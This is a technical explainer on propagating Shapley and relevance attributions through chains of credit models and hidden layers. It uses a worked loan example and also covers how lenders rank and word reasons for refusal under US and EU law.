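Let s_j be the score of the later model's input u_j, Δ_j the change in u_j, and φ_ij the score of feature i in the earlier model that produces u_j. The propagated score of feature i is then

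score of i = Σ_j φ_ij · (s_j / Δ_j).

Suppose a credit bureau computes a risk score of 100 × (a + 3ab) points, where a is 1 for missed payments and b is 1 for high card use. A bank's model then computes a logit of −2 + 0.01 × (risk score) + 1.5c, where c is 1 for a short credit history. An applicant with all three features has 400 points, and the clean baseline has 0. In the bank's model, the risk score gets a relevance of 4 and the short history gets 1.5. Dividing 4 by the 400-point difference gives 0.01 logits per point. The bureau's Shapley values are 250 points for a and 150 for b, and multiplying them by this ratio gives 2.5 and 1.5 logits. These are the exact Shapley values for the whole chain because the bank's model only adds its weighted inputs.

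Completeness holds at every stage. The earlier model's scores for u_j add up to Δ_j, so the propagated scores for all features add up to Σ_j Δ_j · (s_j / Δ_j) = Σ_j s_j. Each stage therefore has the same total as the one after it, and the last model's scores add up to the output difference. If an input hasn't changed, the rule sets its ratio to zero, which doesn't affect the total because the input's Shapley value is also zero.

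G-DeepSHAP uses fast methods for each model type, with an exact formula for linear models, the TreeSHAP algorithm for decision trees, and the rescale rule for neural networks. It must average over the baselines last because each baseline has its own ratios. In the paper's checks, 1,000 baselines were enough for consistent scores.

*From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) applies a related idea to investing. It scores the features of a model that chooses how much of each stock to hold, then uses the chain rule to extend those scores to measures of the portfolio's performance. Because the chain rule uses slopes instead of the ratios of whole changes used in G-DeepSHAP, the scores may not add up to the actual change if the performance measure is nonlinear.

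### Where the propagated scores go wrong

Suppose the first model outputs u = a + 3ab and the next model outputs the smaller of u and 2. Our applicant has u = 4, so the final output is 2, compared with 0 for the clean baseline. The ratio is 2/4 = 1/2, which halves the first model's scores from 2.5 to 1.25 for the missed payment and from 1.5 to 0.75 for high card use.

The exact Shapley values are different. A missed payment alone gives 1, high card use alone gives 0, and both together give 2. The missed payment therefore adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, for an average of 1.5. High card use adds 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5. Propagation gets different values because it halves everything, including the 1 that the missed payment adds by itself, while the limit of 2 removes only part of the joint effect. This error can change a ranking. If the final model also added 0.6 for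 a short history, propagation would rank high card use above short history, even though its exact value is lower.

In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, an early version of the work, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) call passing nonlinear scores back in proportion "clearly an approximation". DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, can reduce the error. On a toy function of four inputs, a variant of that rule came much closer to the exact values than the rescale rule did. RevealCancel doesn't help here because both contributions are positive. Treating the 2.5 and the 1.5 as separate inputs to the final model still gives 1.25 and 0.75, because the first model's scores have already mixed the missed payment's own effect with its share of the joint effect.

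A more serious error can occur when the contributions to an intermediate score nearly cancel. Suppose one feature raises a bureau's score by 1 and another lowers it by 0.99, leaving the applicant 0.01 above a baseline of 0. The bank's decision tree adds 2 to the logit for any score above 0.005. Propagation multiplies each contribution by the ratio of the logit change to the score change, 2/0.01 = 200, which gives the features scores of 200 and −198. These add up to the correct total of 2, but the exact Shapley values are 2 and 0. Even when averaged with 99 other baselines that don't have this problem, this baseline adds 2 and −1.98 to the features' average scores. Large scores of opposite sign from the same sub-model can therefore indicate this error.

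If the contributions cancel completely, the ratio is zero and both features score 0. This happens even if the bank's model is linear, in which case the exact values would be equal and opposite. The paper's proof that the rule is exact for linear models divides by the change in each intermediate output, so it doesn't cover this case.

Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, another fast estimator, has less bias than DeepLIFT but works with fewer types of layers, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022).

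### The home-equity loan experiment

The main test of G-DeepSHAP on a chain of lending models uses a public dataset of applications for home-equity credit lines, where the task is to predict whether the applicant will repay within two years. The researchers split its 22 features among three models:

- A "fraud" model, made of boosted trees, uses three features about when the applicant opened accounts.
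- A "credit" model, a neural network with two hidden layers, uses nine features about past payments and delinquencies.
- The bank's model, again boosted trees, uses the other ten features and the outputs of the first two models.

The researchers trained the fraud model, like the other two, to predict repayment rather than fraud. They explained the predictions for 1,000 applicants against 100 baselines.

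In the bank's own model, the fraud and credit scores were among the most important inputs. Propagating their relevance back showed that the fraud score depended heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the number of months since the last delinquency. Oddly, a low number of months counted in the applicant's favour. This is probably because the dataset uses negative codes, such as −7, for people who have never been delinquent, and a model treats these as very small numbers. If so, the relevance score correctly reflects how the model behaves, but it would be wrong to explain it as "your last delinquency was recent".

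The researchers then replaced each applicant's five most positive or five most negative features with baseline values and measured the change in the output. G-DeepSHAP did about as well as Kernel SHAP and a method that samples random orders, the best of the methods that need access to every model, and was several orders of magnitude faster than both. It did much better than LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case, and was about ten times as fast.

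These results support using G-DeepSHAP to find the most important features, but they are weaker evidence that the sizes of the scores are accurate. In the example with the limit of 2, the propagated and exact scores both rank the missed payment first, so a removal test would give both the same result. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* suggests using the method mainly for debugging and finding leads. For high-stakes decisions, it favors exact methods or models that people can understand directly, although it notes that neither may be feasible when several companies own the models.

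### What the companies have to share

G-DeepSHAP lets each company keep its model private. The bank computes the relevance of its own model's inputs and sends the relevance of the fraud and credit scores to the companies that produced those scores. Each company distributes the relevance it receives among its own features and returns the results, which the bank can pass on to the applicant.

The companies still have to use the same baseline people, because the ratio for each baseline requires that person's outputs from every model. A bureau without records on one of those people can't complete its part. The bureau also has to explain exactly the number it sends to the bank. If it sends a probability but explains the logit, its scores won't add up to the change the bank used. The bank has to send its scores separately for each baseline. With 1,000 applicants, 100 baselines and two sub-models,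 that comes to 200,000 numbers.

The experiment didn't test this cooperation, since one team trained and ran all three models. Some information would also leak in practice. A bank that collects feature scores for thousands of applicants could plot them against the feature values and learn a good deal about the bureau's model.

The companies could avoid the propagation error by sending the bank their models' outputs for every subset of their features. The bank could then compute the final output for any combination of features and estimate the Shapley values of the whole chain without bias. For each applicant and baseline, the fraud company would send 8 numbers for its three features and the credit company 512 for its nine, which would reveal far more about the two models than the scores do.

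The public has an interest in making such exchanges work. The paper cites a 2014 US Federal Trade Commission report, which found that one data broker had 3,000 data segments on nearly every American consumer. Some scores built from such data fall outside older credit laws, and their inputs may correlate with race, which an explanation that stops at the score would not show.

### Chains with unreadable features in the middle

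Unlike a credit score, the features that one network computes for another model usually have no names. In a second experiment with G-DeepSHAP, the researchers trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and removed its last layer. They fed the 100 numbers from the layer below into boosted trees, which learned to recognise zeros with 99.8 percent accuracy. Gradient methods can't score the pixels, because a tree's output changes in steps and has no useful slope.

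The comparison methods each used 100,000 samples per explanation, and G-DeepSHAP was about ten times as fast as the fastest of them. When the researchers replaced the top 10 percent of pixels, G-DeepSHAP did better than Kernel SHAP and LIME, and about as well as the method that samples feature orders. Its heat maps gave relevance to the ring of the zero and the empty space in the middle. The empty space could receive relevance only because the baselines were 100 other digits, many of which have ink there.

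Scores for the intermediate outputs can also be useful. In one experiment, five networks that predict mortality were combined with three final models. Logistic regression relied mainly on the two most accurate networks. With boosted trees as the final model, a high prediction from one of these two networks lowered the overall prediction. The feature scores would not have revealed this, because they were similar for most of the final models.

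Relevance can also be propagated through different kinds of models in series. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) studied a system that summarises small image regions in a long list of numbers, called a Fisher vector, and feeds it to a linear classifier. Relevance was passed from the classifier to the entries of the vector, then to the regions, and finally in equal parts to the pixels of each region. For the class "boat", the system's average precision was 71 percent, compared with 77 percent for a deep network. The heat maps differed much more, showing that the network responded to the boat while the Fisher vector system responded mainly to the water below it.

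*Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) extends propagation to classifiers that compare a case with stored examples. The method rewrites such a classifier as a layered network that makes the same decisions. Explaining a decision then takes about as much computation as running the original classifier twice. The network's output has the same sign as the original output but generally a different size, so the scores explain the decision but can't be summed to get the original output.

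### Relevance at a hidden layer

A neural network is a series of models, because each layer's output is the next layer's input. One can therefore stop the propagation at a hidden layer and treat each unit there as a feature.

In the loan network, the joint effect of 3 then appears as the score of the joint unit, max(0, a + b − 1). One layer further down, propagation splits this score between the missed payment and high card use, so the input scores no longer show that the effect comes from their combination.

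The hidden scores depend on how the network computes its function. In the version that computes ab as a − max(0, a − b), the logit becomes −2 + 4a − 3 · max(0, a − b) + 1.5c. For our applicant, the unit for a would score 4, the unit for max(0, a − b) would score 0, and no unit would show the joint effect of a and b.

Biases also take a share of the output at each layer. In *Quantifying Explanations of Neural Networks in E-Commerce Based on LRP*, Nguyen, Krause and colleagues join several sub-networks for different kinds of customer data into one product recommender. They give each bias its own relevance, so that the relevances of the inputs and biases add up to the output. They then divide the inputs' total relevance by the output to measure how much a recommendation depends on the customer's own data. A recommender trained mostly on men, for example, might recommend men's products to women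 because of its biases.

In the loan network, the inputs' scores add up to 8.5 when biases receive relevance, and the logit is 3.5, so the ratio is about 2.4. A ratio above 1 means the biases pushed against the decision.

### The Normalized Relevance Measure

A hidden unit's relevance score doesn't show where that relevance comes from. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) define relevance for any set of neurons, in any layers. Their basic element is the walk, a path that visits one neuron per layer from the input to the output. They scale the relevance scores of all walks so that together they sum to 1. The scores then behave like probabilities, except that they can be negative.

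A walk's relevance is the output neuron's relevance multiplied by the share that each neuron on the path receives from the one above it. In the loan network, the joint unit receives 6/11 of the output's relevance and passes half of that to the missed payment, so the walk through both has 3/11. There are only four walks with any relevance:

| Walk to the output | Relevance in logits | Normalized relevance |
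|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, through its own unit | 1 | 2/11 |
| Missed payment, through the joint unit | 1.5 | 3/11 |
| High card use, through the joint unit | 1.5 | 3/11 |
| Short history, through its own unit | 1.5 | 3/11 |

Xiong and colleagues derive three quantities from the walks:

- Marginal relevance adds up all the walks through one neuron. It is 5/11 for the missed payment and 6/11 for the joint unit.
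- Joint relevance adds up the walks that pass through the chosen neurons in every layer named. For the missed payment and the joint unit, it is 3/11.
- Conditional relevance divides a joint relevance by a marginal one. Of the missed payment's relevance, (3/11)/(5/11) = 3/5 passes through the joint unit.

The last figure separates the part of the missed payment's score that depends on high card use from the part that doesn't, which the single score of 2.5 cannot do. Existing methods are special cases of joint relevance. Ordinary relevance propagation computes the joint relevance of an input and an output, and concept relevance propagation (Achtibat et al., 2023) adds one chosen hidden neuron between them.

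Listing the walks is impractical for larger networks. A small digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons has 25.7 million walks per class. The framework avoids this with message passing, a standard technique for probabilities:

1. Start with the relevance of the output neuron.
2. Pass it down one layer, according to the shares.
3. If the question names neurons in this layer, set the relevance of all the others to zero.
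4. Continue to the lowest layer named, and add up what remains there.

For the digit classifier, this takes about 233,000 multiplications. The method requires a network without connections that skip layers, but one can always replace such connections with units that copy a value from one layer to the next. The contributions to each neuron must also have a positive sum, which restricts the choice of propagation rule.

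Xiong and colleagues also define an additive relevance, which divides each walk's relevance equally among its neurons. The additive relevance of a set of neurons is the sum of its members' shares. For the missed payment and the joint unit together, it is 5/33 + 6/33 = 1/3. Adding a neuron from another layer usually lowers joint relevance, because fewer walks pass through all the chosen neurons, but it normally raises additive relevance. Joint relevance is therefore suited to tracing one route through the network, and additive relevance to dividing the output among the network's parts. In an image example, the additive heat maps for two sets of neurons looked much alike, while the joint heat maps differed more clearly.

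### How well joint relevance matches the network

To test joint relevance, Xiong and colleagues removed neurons and compared the scores with the output's discrete derivative for the chosen sets of neurons. These are the correlations with that quantity:

| Method | Digit network, 2 layers | Digit network, 3 layers | Image network, channels | Image network, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
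| Sum of single-neuron relevance | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Removing all the neurons together | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.34 |

The large gaps partly reflect which methods were chosen for comparison. Neither of the other methods is designed to measure what passes through several neurons in turn, so a pair of strong neurons can score high even if they are not on the same path. The advantage was small for clusters of neurons in the image network.

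The reference quantity can also count a joint effect twice. In the loan network, it is 3 for the missed payment with the joint unit and 3 again for high card use with the joint unit, while the joint relevance of each pair is 1.5 logits. A high correlation shows that the scores rank routes well, but it is little evidence that their sizes are right.

In another experiment, Xiong and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, on sequences of 100 steps in which only step 80 determined the class. Normalized relevance was highest at step 80. Without normalization, the scores for the earliest steps became enormous because relevance grew at every layer as it was passed backward. The rule they chose for this test does not conserve relevance, so the result supports conservation in general, but not this framework over other rules that conserve relevance.

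### Hidden units without a readable meaning

An engineer can use a hidden unit's high score to decide where to look, but the score doesn't explain the decision to an applicant. "Unit 57 contributed 3" doesn't refer to anything the applicant did or could change. The score may also be based on an impossible case. No applicant with a missed payment and high card use would have a joint unit of 0, so the score doesn't show what would have happened to someone slightly different.

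Researchers usually interpret a unit in an image network by showing which pictures give it the most relevance and which pixels that relevance comes from. When Xiong and colleagues traced the strongest pair of channels for a photograph of a bird, the heat map focused on the bird's head, which the ordinary heat map did not single out. The viewer still has to guess what the pictures have in common, and a concept may be spread over many units. Many channels in their network are highly correlated, so Xiong and colleagues also scored clusters of channels.

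For tabular data, one can sometimes name a unit after its inputs. The joint unit gets half of its relevance from the missed payment and half from high card use, which suggests the name "missed payment with high card use". The name needs a check, because a unit that only adds the two features would have the same split. The discrete derivative of the unit's output is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which confirms that the unit responds to the combination. The engineer can then report the 3 as one named score instead of dividing it between the two inputs.

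## Ranking the scores and wording them as reasons

A declined applicant receives a few sentences rather than a table of scores, so the lender has to decide which scores count as reasons, how to order them, how many to report and how to word them. These choices affect what the applicant reads even when every score is correct. In the loan example, the same network and clean baseline produce three different lists of reasons, depending on whether the lender ranks Shapley values, interaction scores or group relevance.

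### Which scores belong on the list

A reason for refusal should have pushed the output towards refusal, so the lender first drops the scores with the opposite sign. Ranking all the scores by absolute size is useful to an engineer who wants to know what affected the output most, but it could put a long, clean payment record among the reasons an applicant is given for being declined.

Dropping an interaction score because it is negative can overstate the features' relevance. If a missed payment (a) and high card use (b) always occur together, conditional absence gives each a score of 2 and the pair an interaction score of −2. Without the −2, the two reasons would total 4, twice what the features add together. It is better to replace all three scores with one entry for the pair, using its group relevance of 2.

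Single features and combinations can share a list if each score covers a separate part of the total. The Möbius coefficients do this, but group relevance doesn't, because the 4 for a and b together already includes the 1 that a adds by itself. Ranking every possible group by relevance would also put the set of all three features first, with 5.5, which tells the applicant nothing. A workable procedure is:

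1. List the single features and only those combinations that pass an interaction test.
2. Put the candidate with the highest group relevance on the list.
3. Delete every other candidate that shares a feature with it.
4. Repeat until no candidate is above the cut-off.

For our applicant, the candidates are the pair of a and b (4), the short history c (1.5), a (1) and b (0). The procedure picks the pair, deletes a and b, and then picks c. The two scores add up to 5.5.

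Deleting candidates loses part of the total when combinations overlap. In the model where a short history adds a further 1 after a missed payment, the list would show 4 and 1.5, leaving out 1 of the total 6.5. One remedy is to score each new reason by what it adds to the reasons already listed. If the pair is listed first with 4, c then gets 6.5 − 4 = 2.5. These scores depend on the order: if c is listed first, it gets 1.5 and the pair gets 5. In this model, the pair scores higher in either order.

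Features can also overlap in meaning. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (McBurnett, Turner and colleagues), the credit bureau Equifax's account of its own methods, shows a list of four reasons, two of which describe nearly the same fact, the number of accounts 60 days delinquent and the number 30 days delinquent. Grouping such features before scoring them is safer than deleting one afterwards, because the remaining feature may have only part of their combined relevance.

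*Attributing reasons to predictive model scores with local mutual information*, a patent by Kennel and Zoldi for the credit-scoring company FICO, includes a step for removing duplicates. Its method ranks variables by how closely their values are associated with the model's score in a dataset. A variable could therefore rank high because it correlates with something the model uses, which can also happen with conditional absence.

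### Three lists for one applicant

| Ranking by | First | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | missed payment, 2.5 | high card use and short history, tied at 1.5 | none |
| Interaction score | missed payment with high card use, 3 | short history, 1.5 | missed payment by itself, 1 |
| Group relevance, overlaps removed | missed payment with high card use, 4 | short history, 1.5 | none |

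The Shapley list would be worded as: "You missed a payment. You use most of your available card credit. Your credit history is short." The applicant would probably take these as three separate problems and think the last two were equally serious, although lowering card use would help twice as much as having a longer history.

The interaction list would read: "You missed a payment while using most of your card credit. Your credit history is short. You missed a payment." This is the most exact of the three lists, but it is also the oddest to read, because the missed payment appears twice. Few applicants would guess that the last sentence refers to the part of the missed payment's effect that doesn't depend on card use.

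The group list is shorter: "You missed a payment and use most of your card credit. Your credit history is short." But "and" is ambiguous, because it could mean that the two factors had a joint effect or just list two separate problems. An applicant might also conclude that both have to change, although removing the missed payment alone would have been enough for approval.

An extra sentence fixes most of this. The lender could write, "The main reason was a missed payment combined with high card use. High card use counted against you only because of the missed payment. Separately, your credit history is short." Each of these statements is true relative to the clean baseline. This seems the best option for an applicant, but the interaction list and its numbers would be more useful to an auditor who wants to see how the model works.

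### Ties and sampling error

Exact scores can be tied, and estimation errors can change the ranking. Suppose the lender estimates Shapley values from random orderings of the features. With 10 orderings, b ranks above a in 17 percent of runs, although b's true value is lower. With 100 orderings, this happens in fewer than one run in a thousand.

Sampling more random orders cannot settle how b and c rank, because their true values are equal. With 100 random orders, one of them still comes out ahead in 92 percent of runs. If the lender reports only two reasons, whether the applicant reads about card use or credit history depends on chance.

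Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use hypothesis tests to check whether a ranking is more than sampling noise. The tests work on existing scores and can certify the set of the K highest-ranked features, or both the set and its order. They also give two sampling algorithms that find the top K features with a bounded error rate, and they check their guarantees in experiments on SHAP and LIME.

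The loan example shows why the set and the order need separate tests. Over 100 random orders, the difference between a and b averages about 1, with a standard error of 0.3, so a clearly ranks above b. It ranks even more clearly above c. The difference between b and c averages about 0, with a standard error of 0.15. We can therefore certify a as the top feature, but we can't certify any pair as the top two.

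*Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) uses antithetic sampling, which pairs random draws so that their errors tend to cancel, to find the k highest-ranked features. In the loan model, pairing each order with its reverse removes the error and reveals the tie. The lender can then report both features or break the tie with a rule chosen in advance. Ranking them by removal score would be a sensible rule, since these scores (3 for b and 1.5 for c) show how much each change would help.

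A certified ranking can still change when the baseline changes. Hwang, Lee and colleagues found two conflicting top-three lists for one loan refusal, and a test that holds the background fixed might certify both, since each could be right for its own background. In the loan model, replacing the clean applicant with the half-and-half population as the baseline changes the Shapley values to 1.625 for a, 1.125 for b and 0.75 for c, and the tie disappears.

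It is more useful for lenders to fix and document the background records, and then measure how much the ranking depends on them, than to fix the software's random seed. A fixed seed only makes an arbitrary order repeatable. Oh does something similar for labels such as "redundant" and "gated", redrawing the background sample 300 times and reporting how often each feature gets its most common label. The same procedure would show how often a feature comes first.

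### Where to stop

Most lenders stop at a fixed number of reasons, which is easy to apply but can mislead. If eight features each contributed about the same amount, a list of four would look complete but cover only about half of the total. With a limit of two, the Shapley list for our applicant covers 4 of the 5.5, or 73 percent, while the group list covers all of it.

The alternative is to set a threshold for the smallest effect worth mentioning. Oh's default is one tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output over the background records. For the loan model's logit and the half-and-half population, the standard deviation is 1.8 and the threshold is 0.18, so all three features pass. Oh rightly calls the threshold an interpretive parameter, because nothing in the model determines which effects matter to a reader.

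A lender can combine the two rules by dropping every reason below the threshold, reporting up to four of the rest, and recording what share of the total they cover. Even if that share is large, the listed features may not be enough for a refusal by themselves, and the lender would need a different kind of check to find out.

### Points below maximum

Lenders were producing reasons long before they used neural networks. Credit scores normally rise with creditworthiness, and the industry's standard method, points below maximum, measures how many points each feature cost the applicant. McBurnett and colleagues describe the calculation for logistic regression:

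1. Find the value of each feature that gives the highest score.
2. Take the difference between that value and the applicant's.
3. Multiply the difference by the feature's weight.
4. Rank the results and report the top four or five.

Reason codes are short standard phrases such as "number of collections". In a model that only adds up its weighted features, the points an applicant loses on each feature equal that feature's Shapley value, measured against an ideal applicant with the best value for every feature.

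The baseline often matters more than the choice between these two methods. McBurnett and colleagues take a consumer with a score of 600 on a scale that ends at 850. If the baseline is an average score of 675, the Shapley values must add up to −75, usually as a mixture of gains and losses. If it is the maximum score, they must add up to −250, and in a suitable model all of them are losses. McBurnett and colleagues argue that only the comparison with the maximum explains to the consumer why the lender refused. They also reject any explanation that uses other consumers' data, which rules out population averages. This position is stricter than the official commentary on Regulation B, which describes comparisons with other applicants.

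Comparing applicants with an ideal one also has drawbacks. If almost everyone falls far short of the best value for a feature, such as a credit history of several decades, that feature will appear on almost every list of reasons, even for people whose history is longer than average.

The two methods give different results when features have joint effects. Setting one feature at a time to its best value in the loan model gives the removal scores, which count the joint effect twice. But a notice usually lists the reasons without numbers, so it does little harm that the total is too high, and the order correctly shows which single change would help most. The method fails when two bad features can replace each other, because neither would be listed.

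### Equifax's case for constrained networks

Equifax constrains the credit networks in its NeuroDecision product so that increasing a feature can move the score in only one direction, which is the same for every consumer and is determined from the data beforehand. For example, more past-due debt can never raise the score. McBurnett and colleagues compare NeuroDecision with unconstrained models.

A constrained and an unconstrained network with the same 56 inputs were compared on subprime car loans. Ranking the features by points below maximum gave lists that differed between the networks in content or order in 99.79 percent of cases. For one consumer who still owed almost all of an instalment loan, the unconstrained network's top reason was the share still outstanding. But a higher share would have raised that network's score, so a consumer who acted on this reason to improve the score would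 have borrowed more.

The percentage is less informative than it looks, because any difference in order counts as a mismatch and two different models ought to have different reasons. The odd advice about the instalment loan may correctly describe an odd model. McBurnett and colleagues conclude much the same, attributing the problem to how a model is built and not to how it is explained. They work for the company that sells the constrained version. Their better argument is that the constraint need not reduce accuracy much. On 45,000 European personal loan customers, the constrained network had a Gini coefficient (a measure of how well a score separates good borrowers from bad ones) of 0.421, compared with 0.424 for unconstrained boosted trees.

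They claim that a consumer who acts on the reasons will always see the score improve, but the constraint guarantees only that the score won't get worse. The loan model satisfies such a constraint, yet lowering card use doesn't change the score for someone with no missed payment. Even for our applicant, lowering card use would not be enough to get the loan.

The paper makes a convincing case against proxy models, simpler models that lenders fit alongside a network to supply the reasons. Equifax fitted a logistic regression with the same 30 features as one of its networks. Among consumers the network scored at 400, the proxy's scores ranged from 348 to 563. The reasons differed in content or order for 95 percent of consumers, and for one consumer, none of the proxy's four reasons matched the network's four. A mismatch here is an error because the network made the decision and the proxy was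 only supposed to describe it.

### When the reason is a combination

In the European loan model, the features that lost one consumer the most points were combinations that the developers had built into the data before training. The top one combined dwelling type with income, the next combined dwelling type with loan amount, and another combined the consumer's age with the age of the oldest contract. McBurnett and colleagues present this as a success because every score has the expected sign. But "dwelling type combined with income" is hard for the consumer to use, because it doesn't show whether the income was too low for that kind of home or the home was the problem at any income. Dwelling type also appears in two of the reasons.

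FICO has gone further and builds its networks around combinations. Nalborski (2025), in *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable*, a company presentation, describes networks in which each hidden unit reads only two or three features. The method then writes the reasons in advance:

1. Multiply each input by its weight and sort the result into one of three ranges: low, middle or high.
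2. Write a phrase for every combination of ranges. Two inputs have 9 combinations, while six would have 729, too many for anyone to word by hand.
3. For each applicant, rank the hidden units by the absolute size of their contribution to the output.
4. Look up the phrases for the top three.

One unit combines the number of collections of at least $500 with the age of the applicant's credit. If both are unfavourable, the phrase is "High # of collections >= $500 and low credit age". If only the collections stand out, the phrase mentions only them. A fixed label for the unit would name both features even when one played no part.

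Some of the phrases are harder to defend. For example, an applicant with many collections and a long credit history would read that the collections were "offset by high credit age". The phrase helps explain the model, but it is a strange reason for refusal because half of it describes something in the applicant's favour.

Ranking contributions by absolute size can also produce "reasons" for a high-risk score that actually lowered it. In Nalborski's example, six hidden units contribute 1.2, 2.3, 0.2, −0.9, −3.2 and 0.1, so the top three are −3.2, 2.3 and 1.2. Because these have mixed signs, at least one of them lowered the risk score, whichever sign stands for higher risk. Keeping only the contributions towards high risk would remove the error.

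FICO also changes the training so that a few hidden units dominate each score, because lenders normally give only three or four reasons. A short list of reasons then describes the model better, though the presentation doesn't show how much this reduces accuracy.

### Whether readers understand such reasons

A correct reason can still mislead readers, and they can't reliably tell when it has. In the experiment by Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, some scores made people more confident without making their decisions more accurate. The experiment varied how the scores were calculated, not how combinations were worded, so it doesn't show whether "a missed payment combined with high card use" is better than two separate reasons.

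A lender could find out by asking readers questions that have known answers. For our applicant, one could ask:

- Would the lender have approved without the missed payment? (Yes.)
- Would the lender have approved if only card use had been low? (No.)
- Would high card use have counted against someone with no missed payment? (No.)

A reader cannot answer the last question from the Shapley list, but can answer it directly from the wording with the extra sentence. None of the three lists is reliable for answering the first two questions, so it may help to add the effect of each single change when the applicant wants to know it.

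### What US law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants who are refused credit a right to the reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires these to be specific and to include the principal reasons for the decision. Telling applicants that their score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary sets no fixed number but describes more than four reasons as unlikely to help, which is the source of the industry's usual limit of four. It also says that a lender may not leave out a principal reason.

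The rules don't prescribe a scoring method, so they don't decide between the three lists above. According to the commentary, a lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the sentence explaining that card use mattered only because of the missed payment is optional. Combinations also seem acceptable in principle, since the sample form in Regulation B has long included reasons such as excessive obligations in relation to income. That example works well because people already think of debt and income together, which they don't do with dwelling type and loan amount.

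The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) confirmed in May 2022 that these duties also apply to lenders that use complex algorithms. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a law firm's summary of the guidance, explains that a lender has no excuse even if its model is too opaque for the lender to identify the reasons. In September 2023, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders may not tick reasons on the sample form that don't accurately describe what the model did.

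According to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list, the CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders can no longer cite the circular as the bureau's current position, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change.

### What EU law requires

In the EU, the duty to explain comes mainly from data protection law, the GDPR. Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, concerned a customer whom an automated credit check had judged too unreliable for a mobile phone contract. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people in her position have a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Sending her the algorithm or a complex formula would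 not be enough, but the Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

That suggestion fits removal scores better than Shapley values. A removal score can be worded as "Without the missed payment, we would have approved your application", which describes the effect of different data. A Shapley value would be worded as "The missed payment contributed 2.5 of 5.5", which doesn't describe that effect because 2.5 is an average over several hypothetical records.

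BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, reads the judgment broadly in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It argues that an explanation must be detailed enough for people to detect errors or discrimination and decide whether to complain. On that reading, the consumer would need to see the data behind each reason as well as the list of reasons. BEUC wants the same standard to apply to the EU's AI Act.

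Article 86 of that Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken" (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions that significantly affect a person and rely on certain high-risk systems. A legal opinion for the Austrian government, Wendehorst and Dorffner's *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (2025), confirms that these systems include credit scoring but not fraud detection.

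Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and in credit the GDPR often does. Wendehorst and Dorffner cite a 2023 ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA, which extended the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to a bureau's score if the lender's decision depends heavily on it. They think the ruling removed much of the need for Article 86, but that the article still applies more broadly, to any use of a system's output that could substantially influence a decision, such as when a loan officer considers a score carefully and then decides.

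Article 86 should formally be in force already. The AI Act has applied in general since August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027, but it doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, and the law firm Steptoe notes that dates the amendment doesn't address stay the same.

The same regulation also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly after that date. If the rules for credit scoring start in December 2027, a bank could keep using an older model without having to provide explanations under Article 86 of the Act until it significantly redesigns the model. Applicants would still have their rights under the GDPR.

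Article 86 also doesn't specify what form the explanation should take. A manual for Austrian businesses by the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center (2025) notes that the article gives no detailed instructions on how to comply, and BEUC is asking for official guidelines. Until guidelines exist, a lender has to decide for itself whether the "main elements" of a refusal are single features, combinations or both.

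## Giving the smallest set of features that settles the decision

A sufficient set is a set of features whose values fix the decision, whatever allowed values the other features take. A lender's list of reasons can be accurate without being sufficient for a refusal. For our loan applicant, a missed payment (a) and high card use (b) form a sufficient set. The logit is 3.5 with a short credit history (c) and 2 with a long one, so the lender declines either way.

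The set of all features is always sufficient but explains nothing, so researchers look for small sets. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any member makes it insufficient, and smallest if no other sufficient set has fewer members. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, define a necessary feature as one that belongs to every minimal sufficient set.

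| Features kept at the applicant's values | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit the other features allow | −1 | −2 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Settles the decision | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Interaction score | none | none | none | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The minimal sufficient sets are {a, b} and {a, c}, and a is necessary. The set {a, c} settles the decision even though a and c do not interact, because their separate effects are large enough together. A high interaction score doesn't guarantee sufficiency. If the model's constant were −5 instead of −2, the lender would still decline this applicant, with a logit of 0.5, but a and b would no longer be enough, because the logit would be −1 if the applicant had a long history.

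We can find the necessary features without listing any sets. A feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can reverse the decision, because the other features together are then not sufficient. Checking this for yes/no features takes one extra run of the network per feature, and Capdevielle and Cifuentes show that necessity is easy to detect even in neural networks. Here, only the missed payment is necessary.

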